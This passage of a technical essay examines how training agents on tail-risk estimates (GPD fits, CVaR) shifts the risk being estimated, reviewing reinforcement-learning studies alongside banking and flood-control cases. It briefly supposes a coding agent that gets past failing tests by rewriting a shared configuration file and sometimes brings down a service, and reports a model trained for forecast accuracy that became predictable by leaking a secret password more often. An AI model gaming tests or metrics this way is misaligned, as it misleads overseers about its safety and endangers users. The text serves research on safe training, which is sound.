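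The CVaR includes these extreme episodes, but they are too rare to affect it much. The worst 1 in 100,000 contribute about 0.14 to policy B's 99% CVaR of 13.3. The average shift between the policies, measured by the Wasserstein distance, is also small. It is about 0.023 per episode if the episodes that no longer exceed 10 now fall just below 10 and nothing else changes below that level.

This pattern could arise if an agent avoids minor failures by taking actions that occasionally go very wrong. For instance, a coding agent might learn to get past failing tests by rewriting a shared configuration file. It would have fewer moderately bad episodes but would occasionally bring down an entire service.

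Training does not have to produce this trade-off. If the same skill prevents both moderate and extreme failures, minimizing the 99% CVaR will also improve the far tail. The outcome depends on which policies training can reach, and the 99% CVaR gives little information about that. A more extreme target, such as the 99.9% CVaR, would have ranked A and B correctly, but estimating it to the same precision would take many more episodes.

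### Fewer exceedances to fit

A successful update also makes the new tail harder to estimate. A test of 5,000 episodes gives about 100 costs above 10 for policy A but about 50 for policy B. By the earlier approximation, the standard error of the estimated shape rises from 0.12 to about 0.20. The 95% interval for policy B's shape would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.79, so the test could not reliably show that its tail is heavier than policy A's. Matching policy A's standard error would take about 13,600 episodes of policy B.

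A developer might respond to the shortage by keeping the old shape and updating only the share of exceedances, which is easier to measure. With a shape of 0.2 and a share of 1%, the formula gives a 1-in-100,000 cost of 39.8, so the developer would report an improvement from 45.7 when the true value had risen to 84.2.

Lowering the threshold would provide more exceedances, but the GPD is less accurate for moderate costs. It would be particularly unreliable if training had taught the agent to keep costs just below the old threshold of 10, because those costs would reflect the training target and provide little information about what happens when the agent fails badly.

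### When refitting settles

If a developer re-estimates the tail after every update and adjusts the policy to the new estimate, each adjustment shifts the costs again. Whether this process settles depends on how strongly the true tail responds to the estimate.

Suppose a developer gives an agent more freedom when the estimated tail level is low and less when the estimate is high. Suppose also that the next true level is 60 minus b times the current estimate, and that each test measures the true level exactly. Starting from an estimate of 30 with b = 0.5, the next four levels are 45, 37.5, 41.3 and 39.4, and they eventually settle at 40. With b = 1.2, the levels are 24, 31.2, 22.6 and 32.9, and each swing is 20% larger than the one before. In practice, something would eventually limit the swings, such as the developer switching the agent off.

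In both cases, there is an estimate that would come true, 60/(1 + b), which is 40 for b = 0.5 and about 27.3 for b = 1.2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this idea to the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, who showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. Refitting won't necessarily find that forecast.

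Perdomo and colleagues extend this reasoning to models with many parameters. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta^*)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here D(θ*) is the distribution of data after the developer deploys θ*, and ℓ is the loss. Retraining a stable model on the data collected after its deployment returns the same model.

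Their convergence condition involves three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

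$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. In the one-number example with squared-error loss, β and γ are equal and ε is b, so the condition is b < 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may not converge if any of the theorem's assumptions is violated. The standard loss functions for estimating VaR and CVaR consist of straight-line pieces, so they are neither smooth nor strongly convex. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence for them, although refitting can still converge. For a single tail level, refitting converges if any change in the estimate shifts the true level by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

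That requirement becomes stricter further into the tail. Since a shift of size c can change the CVaR by c/α, the sensitivity must be below α to guarantee that the loop settles. For the 99% CVaR, a change of 1 in the estimate must shift the cost distribution by less than 0.01. For the average of the worst 1 in 100,000 episodes, the limit is 0.00001. These are worst-case limits. A loop whose sensitivity is well above them may still settle if the shift falls mostly on ordinary episodes, but a developer who knows only the overall sensitivity cannot assume that it will.

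Sampling error makes the conditions even stricter. The finite-sample version of the theorem halves the permitted sensitivity, to γ/(2β), and guarantees only that the model gets close to the stable point. It also assumes the data have tails lighter than exponential. If the data are costs, this rules out policies A and B and any other policy with a shape of zero or more.

If a developer responds abruptly to the estimate, there may be no stable point. Suppose an agent's tail level is 60 with a certain tool and 20 without it, and the developer removes the tool whenever the latest estimate is 40 or more and restores it otherwise. The level will alternate between 60 and 20. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the retrained model switches endlessly between 1 and 0.

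### Beyond the convergence condition

Slower adjustment can make some unstable loops settle. With b = 1.2, a developer could move the estimate halfway towards each new measurement instead of all the way. Starting from 30, the estimate would go to 27 and then to 27.3, almost exactly the stable value.

No efficient remedy is likely to work for every system with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for that problem. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. But it concerns the hardest cases, so a particular agent may be much easier to stabilize.

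Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this obstacle in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by using a mixture of models. They run a learning method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Each time the system is used, the developer picks at random one of the models produced over these rounds. On the data that result from using this mixture, no single model would have a much lower average loss than the mixture, however the data respond to each model.

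This guarantee holds even when shifts are large or abrupt, but it assumes bounded losses, and a heavy-tailed cost has no upper limit. A developer could impose a cap, such as the largest loss for which the company would be liable. But in the high-probability version of the guarantee, one part of the error is proportional to the cap divided by the square root of the number of rounds. A cap ten times as high would need a hundred times as many rounds to keep that part the same size. Deploying the mixture would also mean still using early versions of the agent, including any that later tests showed to be dangerous.

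### A stable estimate of an unsafe policy

At the stable point in the one-number example, the estimate is correct because the level it predicts is the level that follows. This does not show that 40 is an acceptable level. If the rule were 600 minus half the estimate, refitting would settle just as reliably at 400.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which a stable model is the worst one available. In one version, the model is a number θ between −2 and 2, the data point z is always 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining on fixed data sets θ equal to z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model converges to 0. But once the data have responded to the model, its loss is −0.25θ². This is highest at 0 and lowest at −2 and 2, so retraining moves the model steadily towards the worst value.

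The developer would see no sign of this in the current data. With θ at 0, the data point is also 0, and every other model has a higher loss on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Finding the better models would require deploying a different one and observing how the data change, which is risky if the change might include a catastrophic failure.

A stable estimate can still be wrong if the fitted family of distributions cannot represent the true tail. The fit is then only the best that the family allows, and it may match the costs in the test but misestimate the 1-in-100,000 cost.

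An estimate can also stop changing while the policy keeps changing. Policy C has costs above 10 in 1% of episodes, with a scale of 2.67 and a shape of 0.2. Its 99% CVaR is 13.3, the same as policy B's, but its 1-in-100,000 cost is 49.7 instead of 84.2. If training moved the agent from C to B, a developer who tracked only the 99% CVaR would see it stay at 13.3.

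## What happened when systems were trained on tail estimates

Since 2023, several research groups have trained simulated agents to minimize a fitted tail or keep it below a limit. The agents usually became safer by the measures the researchers reported. Few experiments show whether the tail estimate was still right for the final policy, because most tracked average costs, compared trained policies only with each other, or took the tail from the trained network.

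### A fitted tail inside a cost limit

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a GPD quantile to the cost limit that an agent must respect while it learns. Their method, EVO, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs of each episode.
2. Take the average cost as a threshold and collect the costs above it, along with rescaled costs from earlier policies.
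3. Fit a GPD to the excesses and calculate one of its quantiles.
4. Look for the policy with the highest reward whose average cost plus that quantile is within the limit.
5. Search only within a trust region, which caps how much the action probabilities may change on average.
6. Run the new policy and fit the GPD again.

In the notation of the earlier VaR formula, the constraint is

$$J+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]\le d$$

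where J is the average cost, ζ is the share of episodes that cost more than J, and d is the limit. If the fit is right, the probability of a cost above d is at most p.

The average is a low threshold for a method that relies on extreme value theory. If costs were exponentially distributed, 37% of episodes would exceed the average. During training, EVO also lowers p when the average cost is above the limit and raises p when it is below the limit. Once p reaches ζ, the second term is zero and only the average matters, so a policy whose average stays below the limit gradually loses its tail margin.

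Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight tasks. In four, a simulated robot or car drove to goals among hazards or circled inside a boundary. In the other four, a simulated body such as an ant or a humanoid moved as fast as it could and incurred a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The cost limit was 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They trained EVO on each task for 10 million steps with each of six random seeds.

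In the speed tasks, EVO's average cost stayed below the limit of 25 throughout training. In the driving tasks, it started above the limit, fell quickly and then stayed below. EVO earned rewards similar to those of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older method that limits only the average cost. CPO exceeded the limit in one driving task. Training took 11.4 hours with CPO and about half an hour longer with EVO, and the GPD fits accounted for about eight seconds of the difference.

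### Average costs and individual episodes

Gao and colleagues describe these results as zero constraint violations, but they base this on curves of average cost. Many episodes can exceed the limit of 25 even when the average is below it. If costs were exponentially distributed with a mean of 20, 29% of episodes would exceed the limit. Gao and colleagues make the same objection to methods that constrain only the average.

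The paper reports the number of episodes that broke the limit only as part of a combined score. This score is the average return divided by the sum of the violation rate and a small constant, then normalized. EVO has the highest score in seven of the eight tasks, but readers cannot recover the violation rate from the score.

The main theorem also concerns the average. It states that the next policy's average cost satisfies

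$$J_{\text{new}}\le d-q+e$$

where q is the GPD quantile and e is an allowance for error that grows with the size of the policy change. If q is at least e, the average is within the limit. The argument works for any non-negative q, so it shows the benefit of a safety margin whether or not the GPD fits. When Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted quantile with a constant, the agent still kept within the limit but earned less reward.

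A second theorem, on the probability of exceeding the limit, assumes that the fitted GPD describes the updated policy, although the algorithm can only fit costs from policies that have already run. The trust region does not justify this assumption, because a small average change can include a large change in the tail. The theorem also states that EVO breaks the limit less often than methods that constrain the average, but the proof compares only upper bounds on the two probabilities, and the method with the smaller upper bound could still have the higher probability.

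The experiments could not have settled the matter for very rare costs. Ten million steps make only 10,000 full-length episodes, and most of those came from policies that later updates replaced. Gao and colleagues showed that a GPD fitted the training costs better than a normal distribution, but they did not test its extreme quantiles on fresh episodes from the final policy.

### Reusing costs from earlier policies

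Successful updates made extreme costs rarer as training went on. This left fewer exceedances to fit, so the GPD fit varied more when Gao and colleagues left out samples from earlier policies. Their main comparisons used only 20 samples per fit. Even if all 20 were exceedances, the standard error for a shape of 0.2 would be about 0.27 by the earlier approximation.

EVO reuses an old sample by multiplying the sample's cost by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This can correct an average but not, in general, a quantile. Suppose the old policy took a risky action, with a cost of 100, in half of its episodes and a safe action, with a cost of 10, in the rest. The new policy takes the risky action in only 10% of episodes. The ratio is 0.2 for risky episodes and 1.8 for safe ones, so the rescaled costs are 20 and 18. Their average is 19,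 which is the new policy's average cost. But the highest rescaled cost is 20, while the new policy still has a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes.

The standard correction weights each episode by the ratio and leaves its cost unchanged, as Angell and colleagues did for harmful answers. An episode with many steps is weighted by the product of the ratios for all its actions. EVO instead rescales the costs, which is likely to make the tail look too light, because training makes costly actions less probable and the rescaling then shrinks the highest costs.

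### An earlier method for robots

In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somayaji, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed the GPD inside the critic, the part of an agent that predicts the future reward of an action. They fitted it to samples from the critic's own predicted distribution. Their main theoretical result is that repeated updates make the critic's predictions converge. According to their slides, this holds for a fixed policy. In practice, however, the policy changes throughout training.

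The CVaR they report comes from the critic's predictions, so it is not an independent check. For the walking and running tasks, they also ran five trained agents for one episode each. In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot had to avoid leaning too far, their agents exceeded the permitted angle in 3.0% of steps, compared with 14.8% to 20.2% for three other methods. But their agents' average overshoot was larger, at 0.41 versus 0.17 to 0.21 for the others.

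Policy B in the earlier example also had fewer but larger exceedances. Five episodes are little evidence, however, and the training penalty was the same size however far the robot leaned, so training gave the agents no direct incentive to avoid large overshoots. The result may reflect a poorly chosen penalty more than a fault in the tail estimate.

### Hedging with fresh price histories

Simulated finance allows a better check because researchers can generate as many new price histories as they need. A bank that sells a call option must pay the buyer any amount by which a share's price exceeds a fixed level, called the strike, on a given date. The bank can hedge by trading, and its cost is the remaining loss.

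In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) trained a hedging policy whose only adjustable number was the share of one kind of option risk to offset. They refitted the GPD at each training step and minimized the estimated 99.9% CVaR. They simulated a million price histories for each of several values of that share to find the true CVaR.

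They also ran a simpler test with costs drawn from a known GPD. Each step used 2,000 costs and targeted the 99.8% CVaR, so only four costs lay beyond the target quantile. The GPD method approached the best policy faster than the usual method of averaging those four costs, and its advantage was larger when the tail was heavier.

Their method changes one parameter at a time and repeats the simulation, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoid this by calculating the GPD parameters directly from the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

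$$\hat\xi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right),\qquad \hat\sigma=\bar Y(1-\hat\xi)$$

These formulas are smooth, so the program can calculate how every weight in the network affects the estimated CVaR. At each step, it simulates losses under the current policy and uses goodness-of-fit tests to choose a threshold between the 80th and 99th percentiles. It then fits the GPD and adjusts the network. If no threshold passes, it averages the worst observed losses instead. The program also keeps the GPD's shape parameter between 0 and 0.5, so the fitted tail cannot be very heavy.

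Their main test used a share price of 100, a strike of 140 and 63 trading days. About 2.5% of price histories contained a sudden jump, usually upward. They trained one policy on the GPD estimate and another on the observed CVaR, then tested both on new price histories.

| Loss on fresh price histories | Trained on observed CVaR | Trained on GPD estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary histories: average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
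| 100,000 ordinary histories: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 100,000 ordinary histories: largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme histories: average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme histories: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| 3,000 extreme histories: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme histories are the 0.1% with the largest payments from the bank to the buyer, before any hedging. It takes about three million ordinary histories to produce 3,000 of them, so this test reaches much further into the tail than the ordinary one. The GPD-trained policy kept its advantage when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training histories from 50,000 to 400,000.

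But they chose the extreme histories by what happened in the market, and a policy could have its worst losses in other histories, for example after buying too many shares before a fall. They caution that the result does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. They compared the two policies with each other but did not compare the final GPD estimate with the CVaR on fresh histories.

These settings favour tail estimates. The simulated market does not react to the bank, and each fit uses fresh losses from the current policy. In the tests with a known optimum, the policy could change only the scale of the cost distribution, not its shape, so it could not reduce moderate losses while making extreme ones worse.

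### Why a tail forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, trained models to make a tail forecast accurate instead of making the tail small. They used Jones and colleagues' forecast, which extends a line through the ten highest risk scores in an evaluation. They showed that its error for the worst task in a deployment has the form

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}$$

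The rank term T arises because the ten highest scores are random. This noise tends to make the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches a given rarity only at a higher score. The forecast is therefore too high on average, even if the tail is exactly exponential. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast matches the worst score expected from a deployment about 4.6 times as large as the actual one. Training can shrink this error by compressing the whole tail. Otherwise, the error depends only on the number of scores in the fit and the ratio of deployment size to evaluation size.

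The curvature term C arises when the tail bends between the rarity reached in evaluation and the rarity reached in deployment. A tail lighter than exponential makes the forecast too high, and a heavier one makes it too low.

The occupancy term G applies when a rare kind of failure occurs in the deployment but not in the evaluation. It equals the amount by which the worst failure of that kind exceeds the worst ordinary failure. Because G is subtracted, it can cancel the usual overestimate and leave the forecast far too low. Correcting the forecast afterwards cannot remove this error case by case, because an evaluation without the rare kind contains no sign of it.

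The remainder can also be large if the tail is bounded or falls off as a power of the score. For real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat collection, the forecast was too high on average for four scores, including response length and toxicity, and too low for a fifth. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute much of the overestimation to scores that approach an upper limit, because a straight-line forecast continues past that limit.

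### Training for predictability

Since the model's behaviour determines the curvature and occupancy terms, training can reduce them. The forecastability loss of Schwarzer and Niekum is

$$L=\sum_j w_j\left(\hat Q_j-Y_j\right)^2$$

where Yⱼ is the j-th highest score in the deployment set and Q̂ⱼ is the forecast for it. The sum covers only scores rarer than any the evaluation reaches, and the weights give each tenfold range of deployment sizes equal importance. Training adjusts the model to reduce L, which can change both the forecast and the actual scores.

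When used without restriction, this loss often made models predictable by making them riskier. In one illustration, a model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% chance of revealing the password, and the actual chance was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the actual chance was 98.3%. The forecast became accurate because the model now revealed the password almost every time on its worst prompts.

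This happens partly because the rank term usually makes the forecast too high. Raising the actual risk then reduces the error just as well as lowering the forecast. When the forecast is too low, the model can also reduce the error by behaving worse on the evaluation tasks, which raises the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum block these routes with an improvement mask. Before each update, they work out whether reducing L would raise or lower each task's risk score, and they discard the contribution of every task whose score would rise. A deployment task therefore affects training only if its forecast is too low, and the update is then meant to make that task safer. For the ten evaluation scores, they calculate the direction of change from the formula for the fitted line. Risks can still rise under the mask, because an update aimed at one task can change the model's behaviour on others. They add a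 separate penalty to help preserve the model's other abilities.

The model also memorized the evaluation when the split between evaluation and deployment tasks was fixed. Training raised the scores of the particular tasks used to fit the line but not those of the deployment tasks, so the forecast error was small on the training data and orders of magnitude larger on held-out data. Drawing a new random split at every step solved this problem.

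### The password game and the gridworld

In the main password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, a one-token password and told the model never to reveal it. They calculated the risk score from the probability that the next token would be the password. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, but about 0.3% contained strings the researchers had optimized to make the original model leak it. Each evaluation had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891, so an evaluation would usually contain none of these optimized attacks and a deployment would contain about three. In each of ten runs, they trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

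On the held-out passwords, training with the mask reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold. The typical forecast had been off by a factor of about 57 and was now off by a factor of about 1.8. Adding a simple correction fitted to past forecasts brought the reduction in squared error to about 75-fold. Ordinary fine-tuning, which directly lowers the leak probability on the same prompts, reduced the squared error less than 20-fold, even with the correction.

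Training with the forecastability loss and ordinary fine-tuning each lowered the leak probability on the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude. The forecastability loss therefore did not make the model safer than fine-tuning did, but it changed the model's responses to unrelated prompts over 100 times less. The low leak probabilities are limited evidence of safety, because the researchers had optimized the attacks against the original model. An attacker who optimized new ones against the trained model might do much better.

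The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, a larger model. In three runs, training reduced the squared forecast error 1.4-fold, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 9, down from about 12. Before training, the forecasts were already better than for the small model, which left less to gain, but after training they were worse than for the small model.

In the gridworld experiment, an agent had ten steps to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The risk score was the agent's regret, which is the best possible policy's expected reward minus the agent's. Each evaluation had 96 layouts and each deployment had 1,920. The table gives held-out averages over 30 runs.

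| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction in worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 6-fold | none |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and correction | 26-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Forecastability training | 14-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Forecastability training and correction | 52-fold | 3.5-fold |

Forecast errors were more regular after forecastability training than after ordinary fine-tuning, so a simple correction removed more of them. Without the correction, forecastability training improved the forecast no more than ordinary fine-tuning did. On ordinary tasks, the agent earned 1.27 times its original reward after forecastability training, compared with 1.18 times after ordinary fine-tuning.

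The held-out passwords and layouts were new, but they tested kinds of failure already in the training data, including optimized attacks and dense traps. Those failures could therefore affect the loss. A kind of failure missing from all the training data would have no direct effect on the loss, and the occupancy error would probably remain. The deployments were only about 20 times as large as the evaluations, so these results provide little evidence about forecasts for millions of tasks.

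### A good target can be a poor estimate

In the test with a known optimum, Davar and colleagues found that the CVaR estimate still contained error after training had reached the best policy. This is possible because training depends on the difference between the estimates for two similar policies. The researchers simulated both policies with the same random numbers and used the same threshold for both fits, so much of the error was common to both estimates and cancelled out. That error remains in the estimate for a single policy, so a developer can use a GPD estimate to improve a policy and still need a separate test to measure how risky the result is.

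The password-leaking model shows that accuracy alone is not enough as a training target either. A developer who rewards accurate forecasts also has to penalize the risk itself or block updates that would increase it.

None of these studies fitted a tail before an update and compared that estimate with fresh costs afterwards, so they do not measure how far a policy moves away from the estimate it is trained on. This experiment would be fairly simple in a simulator. If an estimated 1-in-100,000 cost level were still correct after training, a million fresh episodes from the final policy should contain about ten costs above it. If training had made such costs ten times as likely, there would be about 100.

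## Cases where acting on a risk estimate changed the risk

Banks and flood authorities have acted on tail estimates for decades, and researchers in both fields have studied how those actions change the risk. The evidence from banking is mostly theoretical models. Flood researchers have more data, but most of their studies show statistical associations, and causal estimates are rare.

### A trader with a VaR limit

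A bank can limit a trader's risk by capping the probability of a loss above a set amount. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out the best response to such a limit. Their trader maximizes the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date T, subject to

$$\Pr\left(W(T)\ge w\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where W(T) is the final wealth, w is a floor, and α is the permitted probability of ending below the floor. The trader can buy insurance against any market outcome. For a given probability, insurance costs most for the outcomes in which the whole market does worst.

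The limit restricts how often wealth falls below the floor but not how far. The trader therefore lets wealth fall below the floor only in the worst outcomes, where insurance is most expensive and whose total probability is exactly α. In moderately bad outcomes, the trader buys enough insurance to end exactly at the floor. Paying for that insurance leaves the trader with less wealth in all other outcomes, including the worst ones, than without a limit.

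The table applies Basak and Shapiro's formulas to the settings in their graphs. The trader has logarithmic utility and a one-year horizon, the floor is 90% of initial wealth, and α is 1%. The last column shows an alternative limit they propose.

| Loss as a share of initial wealth | No limit | VaR limit | Limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing more than 10% | 28% | 1% | 3% |
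| 99% VaR | 55% | 10% | 26% |
| 99% CVaR | 60% | 65% | 35% |

The VaR limit reduces the average shortfall below the floor, counting years without a shortfall as zero, from about 5% of initial wealth to about 0.5%. But in the worst 1% of years, the trader loses 65% on average with the limit, compared with 60% without it.

The trader's VaR is also exactly right, since losses exceed 10% in 1% of years. Extrapolating beyond it would fail, because the trader never loses between 10% and 60%. A bank that observed 100 independent years would have a 37% chance of seeing no loss above 10%, and a curve fitted to the losses it did see would not show the jump to 60%. Risk also moved into the far tail with policies A and B, but that example assumed the shift, while here it results from optimizing against the limit.

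The alternative limit caps the present value of shortfalls below the floor, at 1% of initial wealth in this example. A large shortfall uses more of this allowance than a small one, so the trader buys partial insurance even for the worst outcomes and does better in them than a trader with no limit. This supports rules that account for the size of losses. It doesn't prove that a CVaR limit would work equally well, because Basak and Shapiro's alternative counts shortfalls below a fixed floor, not losses beyond a quantile.

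They also found that a VaR limit can lead a trader to take more risk before the deadline. When the market has fallen so far that wealth may end below the floor, the trader holds more stocks than a trader without a limit would, because a recovery could still bring wealth back to the floor.

These are mathematical results about an idealized trader who knows every probability and can trade continuously. Basak and Shapiro suggest that the model might explain large losses at some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they did not test it on those firms' trades. The size of the effect also depends on the assumed market. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) added sudden price jumps to the model and found that the trader moved closer to full insurance, which reduced the effect.

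### Many firms acting on similar estimates

A small trader that acts on a risk estimate changes only its own exposure, but many firms acting on similar estimates can change how the market behaves. In *The emperor has no clothes*, Danielsson (2002) argues that market data depend on how firms behave, so statistics from stable periods give little guidance about crises. He warns that value-at-risk regulation may in some cases increase the risk to individual firms and the financial system. In *The myth of the riskometer*, Danielsson (2009) adds that the financial system changes as soon as firms start using a model.

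Suppose each firm's VaR is proportional to its holdings times estimated price volatility. If the estimated volatility rises by 25%, a firm at its limit must sell 20% of its holdings. One firm's sale would barely move the price. But if most large firms have similar models and limits, they will all sell at once, which lowers the price and raises the estimated volatility again.

In *Asset price dynamics with value-at-risk constrained traders*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2001) simulated a market with this kind of feedback and found that prices were lower when traders widely used VaR limits than when they did not. Basak and Shapiro extended their own model to a whole market and found that VaR limits made stock prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones.

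*The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, 2002) gives a more favourable account of risk limits. In Basak and Shapiro's model, all the limits expire on a known date while trading continues, which makes prices jump. Berkelaar et al. considered this unrealistic and instead applied the limit at the end of the investors' planning period. VaR limits then generally reduced volatility and usually made severe losses less likely. The tail of losses still grew heavier in some cases, typically when the permitted probability α was high or investors preferred to consume much of their wealth early.

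The models therefore give different answers on whether VaR limits usually calm a falling market, and none estimates how the limits affect a real market. Danielsson found that a VaR forecast for IBM shares, perhaps the easiest exercise in risk modelling, was accurate only to within about 30%. That is a reason to distrust such forecasts, but it doesn't show that firms' reactions caused the errors.

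### Dams and the size of floods

Flood researchers distinguish hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is how often water reaches a given level, exposure is the people and property in the water's path, and vulnerability is how badly a flood would harm them. A dam mainly changes the hazard downstream.

López and Francés (2013), in *Non-stationary flood frequency analysis in continental Spanish rivers*, measured this change with a reservoir index. They studied the highest daily flow in each year from 1950 to 2007 at 20 river gauges, 12 of which had dams upstream. The index for a gauge is

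$$RI=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{A_T}\cdot\frac{C_i}{C_T}$$

where N is the number of reservoirs upstream. Aᵢ is the area that drains into reservoir i, and A_T is the area that drains to the gauge. Cᵢ is the reservoir's capacity, and C_T is the average volume of water that passes the gauge in a year. A reservoir that collects water from half the area and can hold 60% of a year's flow adds 0.3 to the index. The index rises whenever a new reservoir opens, so it records both the date and the scale of the intervention.

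López and Francés let the parameters of the flood distribution depend on this reservoir index and on measures of winter climate. The index was a significant covariate at six of the 12 gauges with dams, the same six where it had risen above 0.25, the paper's threshold between slight and strong regulation. At four of these six, graphs of the estimated 100-year flood show a clear fall after dam construction, but the paper does not give figures for the size of the fall.

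At one gauge in the Duero basin, the paper's estimate of the 100-year flood ranged from 1,899 cubic metres per second in 1968 to 223 in 1988, while a stationary model gave 989 for every year. Dams had little to do with this change, because the index at that gauge was only 0.014 and the fitted model used only a climate covariate. Someone who knew only that the gauge had dams upstream might have credited them with the eightfold reduction.

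Recording the causes also improved predictions. López and Francés fitted models to the data up to 1990 and used them to predict floods from 1991 to 2007 at two gauges, one slightly and one strongly regulated. A model that depended only on time continued the earlier decline and underestimated the later floods. The model with climate and reservoir covariates did better, although it needed the covariate values for 1991 to 2007.

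This is still a statistical association. Engineers did not choose dam sites at random, and other changes in a river basin, such as new farmland, may have happened at the same time. The index also measures how much water the reservoirs can hold, not how their operators release it. However, the physical mechanism is well understood, and the pattern across the 12 gauges fits it. The study does not examine whether a flood estimate prompted each dam's construction, so it is less informative about how people respond to risk estimates.

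### Levees and where people build

A levee also reduces the hazard, but it can attract people to the land behind it. In 1964, engineers built new levees around the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved into the protected area. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees, and the flood killed about 6,000 people, according to *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (2020). Researchers call this the levee effect. The safe development paradox is a broader term that also covers measures such as maps and insurance that encourage people to build in dangerous places.

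The Char Jabbar case alone cannot show how many people would have moved there without the levees. *The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect of levees across the European Union with an agent-based model, a simulation in which governments and households make their own decisions. Governments raise levees when the expected benefits exceed the costs. "Reactive" governments consider raising them only after a flood, and "proactive" ones consider it every six years. Households decide whether to flood-proof their homes, and they tend to underestimate the risk when there has been no recent flood.

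By 2050, under a high-emissions climate scenario, the expected damage to homes was about €4.5 billion a year with proactive governments and about €10 billion with reactive ones. Higher dikes therefore reduced the average risk by more than half. But when an extreme flood occurred, it caused more damage under proactive governments, on average 4.4% more for a 100-year flood and 8.6% more for a 1,000-year flood.

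Exposure and vulnerability both contributed to the increase. About 76 million people lived in flood-prone areas in the proactive scenario, compared with 66 million in the population projections that ignored the effect of dikes. The average share of residential areas with flood-proofed or raised buildings was 36% with proactive governments and 39% with reactive ones. Population growth seems to have mattered more than the loss of household precautions, which Haer and colleagues consider the main cause of the extra damage. In their totals for 1,000-year floods, including the effect of dikes and floods on population growth added about €67 billion of damage with proactive governments and €14 billion with reactive ones. The difference, €53 billion, is most of the €84 billion gap between the two scenarios. These totals add up floods in every region, which would not all happen at once.

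Expected annual damage barely changed when the model included the population response, because frequent floods dominate that average. An authority tracking only the average would have missed the growing damage from extreme floods.

But the increase was avoidable. In another scenario, governments were proactive and households judged the flood risk correctly, for example because insurers offered discounts for flood-proofing. Total damage from 1,000-year floods was €88 billion lower in that scenario than when governments were reactive and households misjudged the risk.

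These results come from a simulation, but one of its inputs is close to a causal estimate. Husby and colleagues (2014) compared population growth in Dutch municipalities before and after an increase in flood protection, using municipalities without an increase as a comparison group. They estimated that growth was faster in each of the 15 years after the increase. This is evidence of causation if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The evidence would be weaker if the government had strengthened dikes where it already expected towns to grow. Haer and colleagues also had to apply the Dutch figures to the rest of Europe, but doubling the population effect in the simulation raised the damage from a flood by only about 6% on average.

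### A line on a flood map

Official flood maps in the United States are a more direct example of people acting on an estimate. They mark the area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Buyers there must meet building requirements, and they must buy flood insurance if they borrow from a federally backed or regulated lender. These rules don't apply a few metres outside the area, where the risk may be nearly the same.

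An official of the US Army Corps of Engineers explained in *Unnatural Disaster* (2008) that floodplain management ends in the area behind a levee once the levee meets the requirements of the national flood insurance programme. An estimate that the levee is strong enough therefore allows development that would increase the damage if the levee failed.

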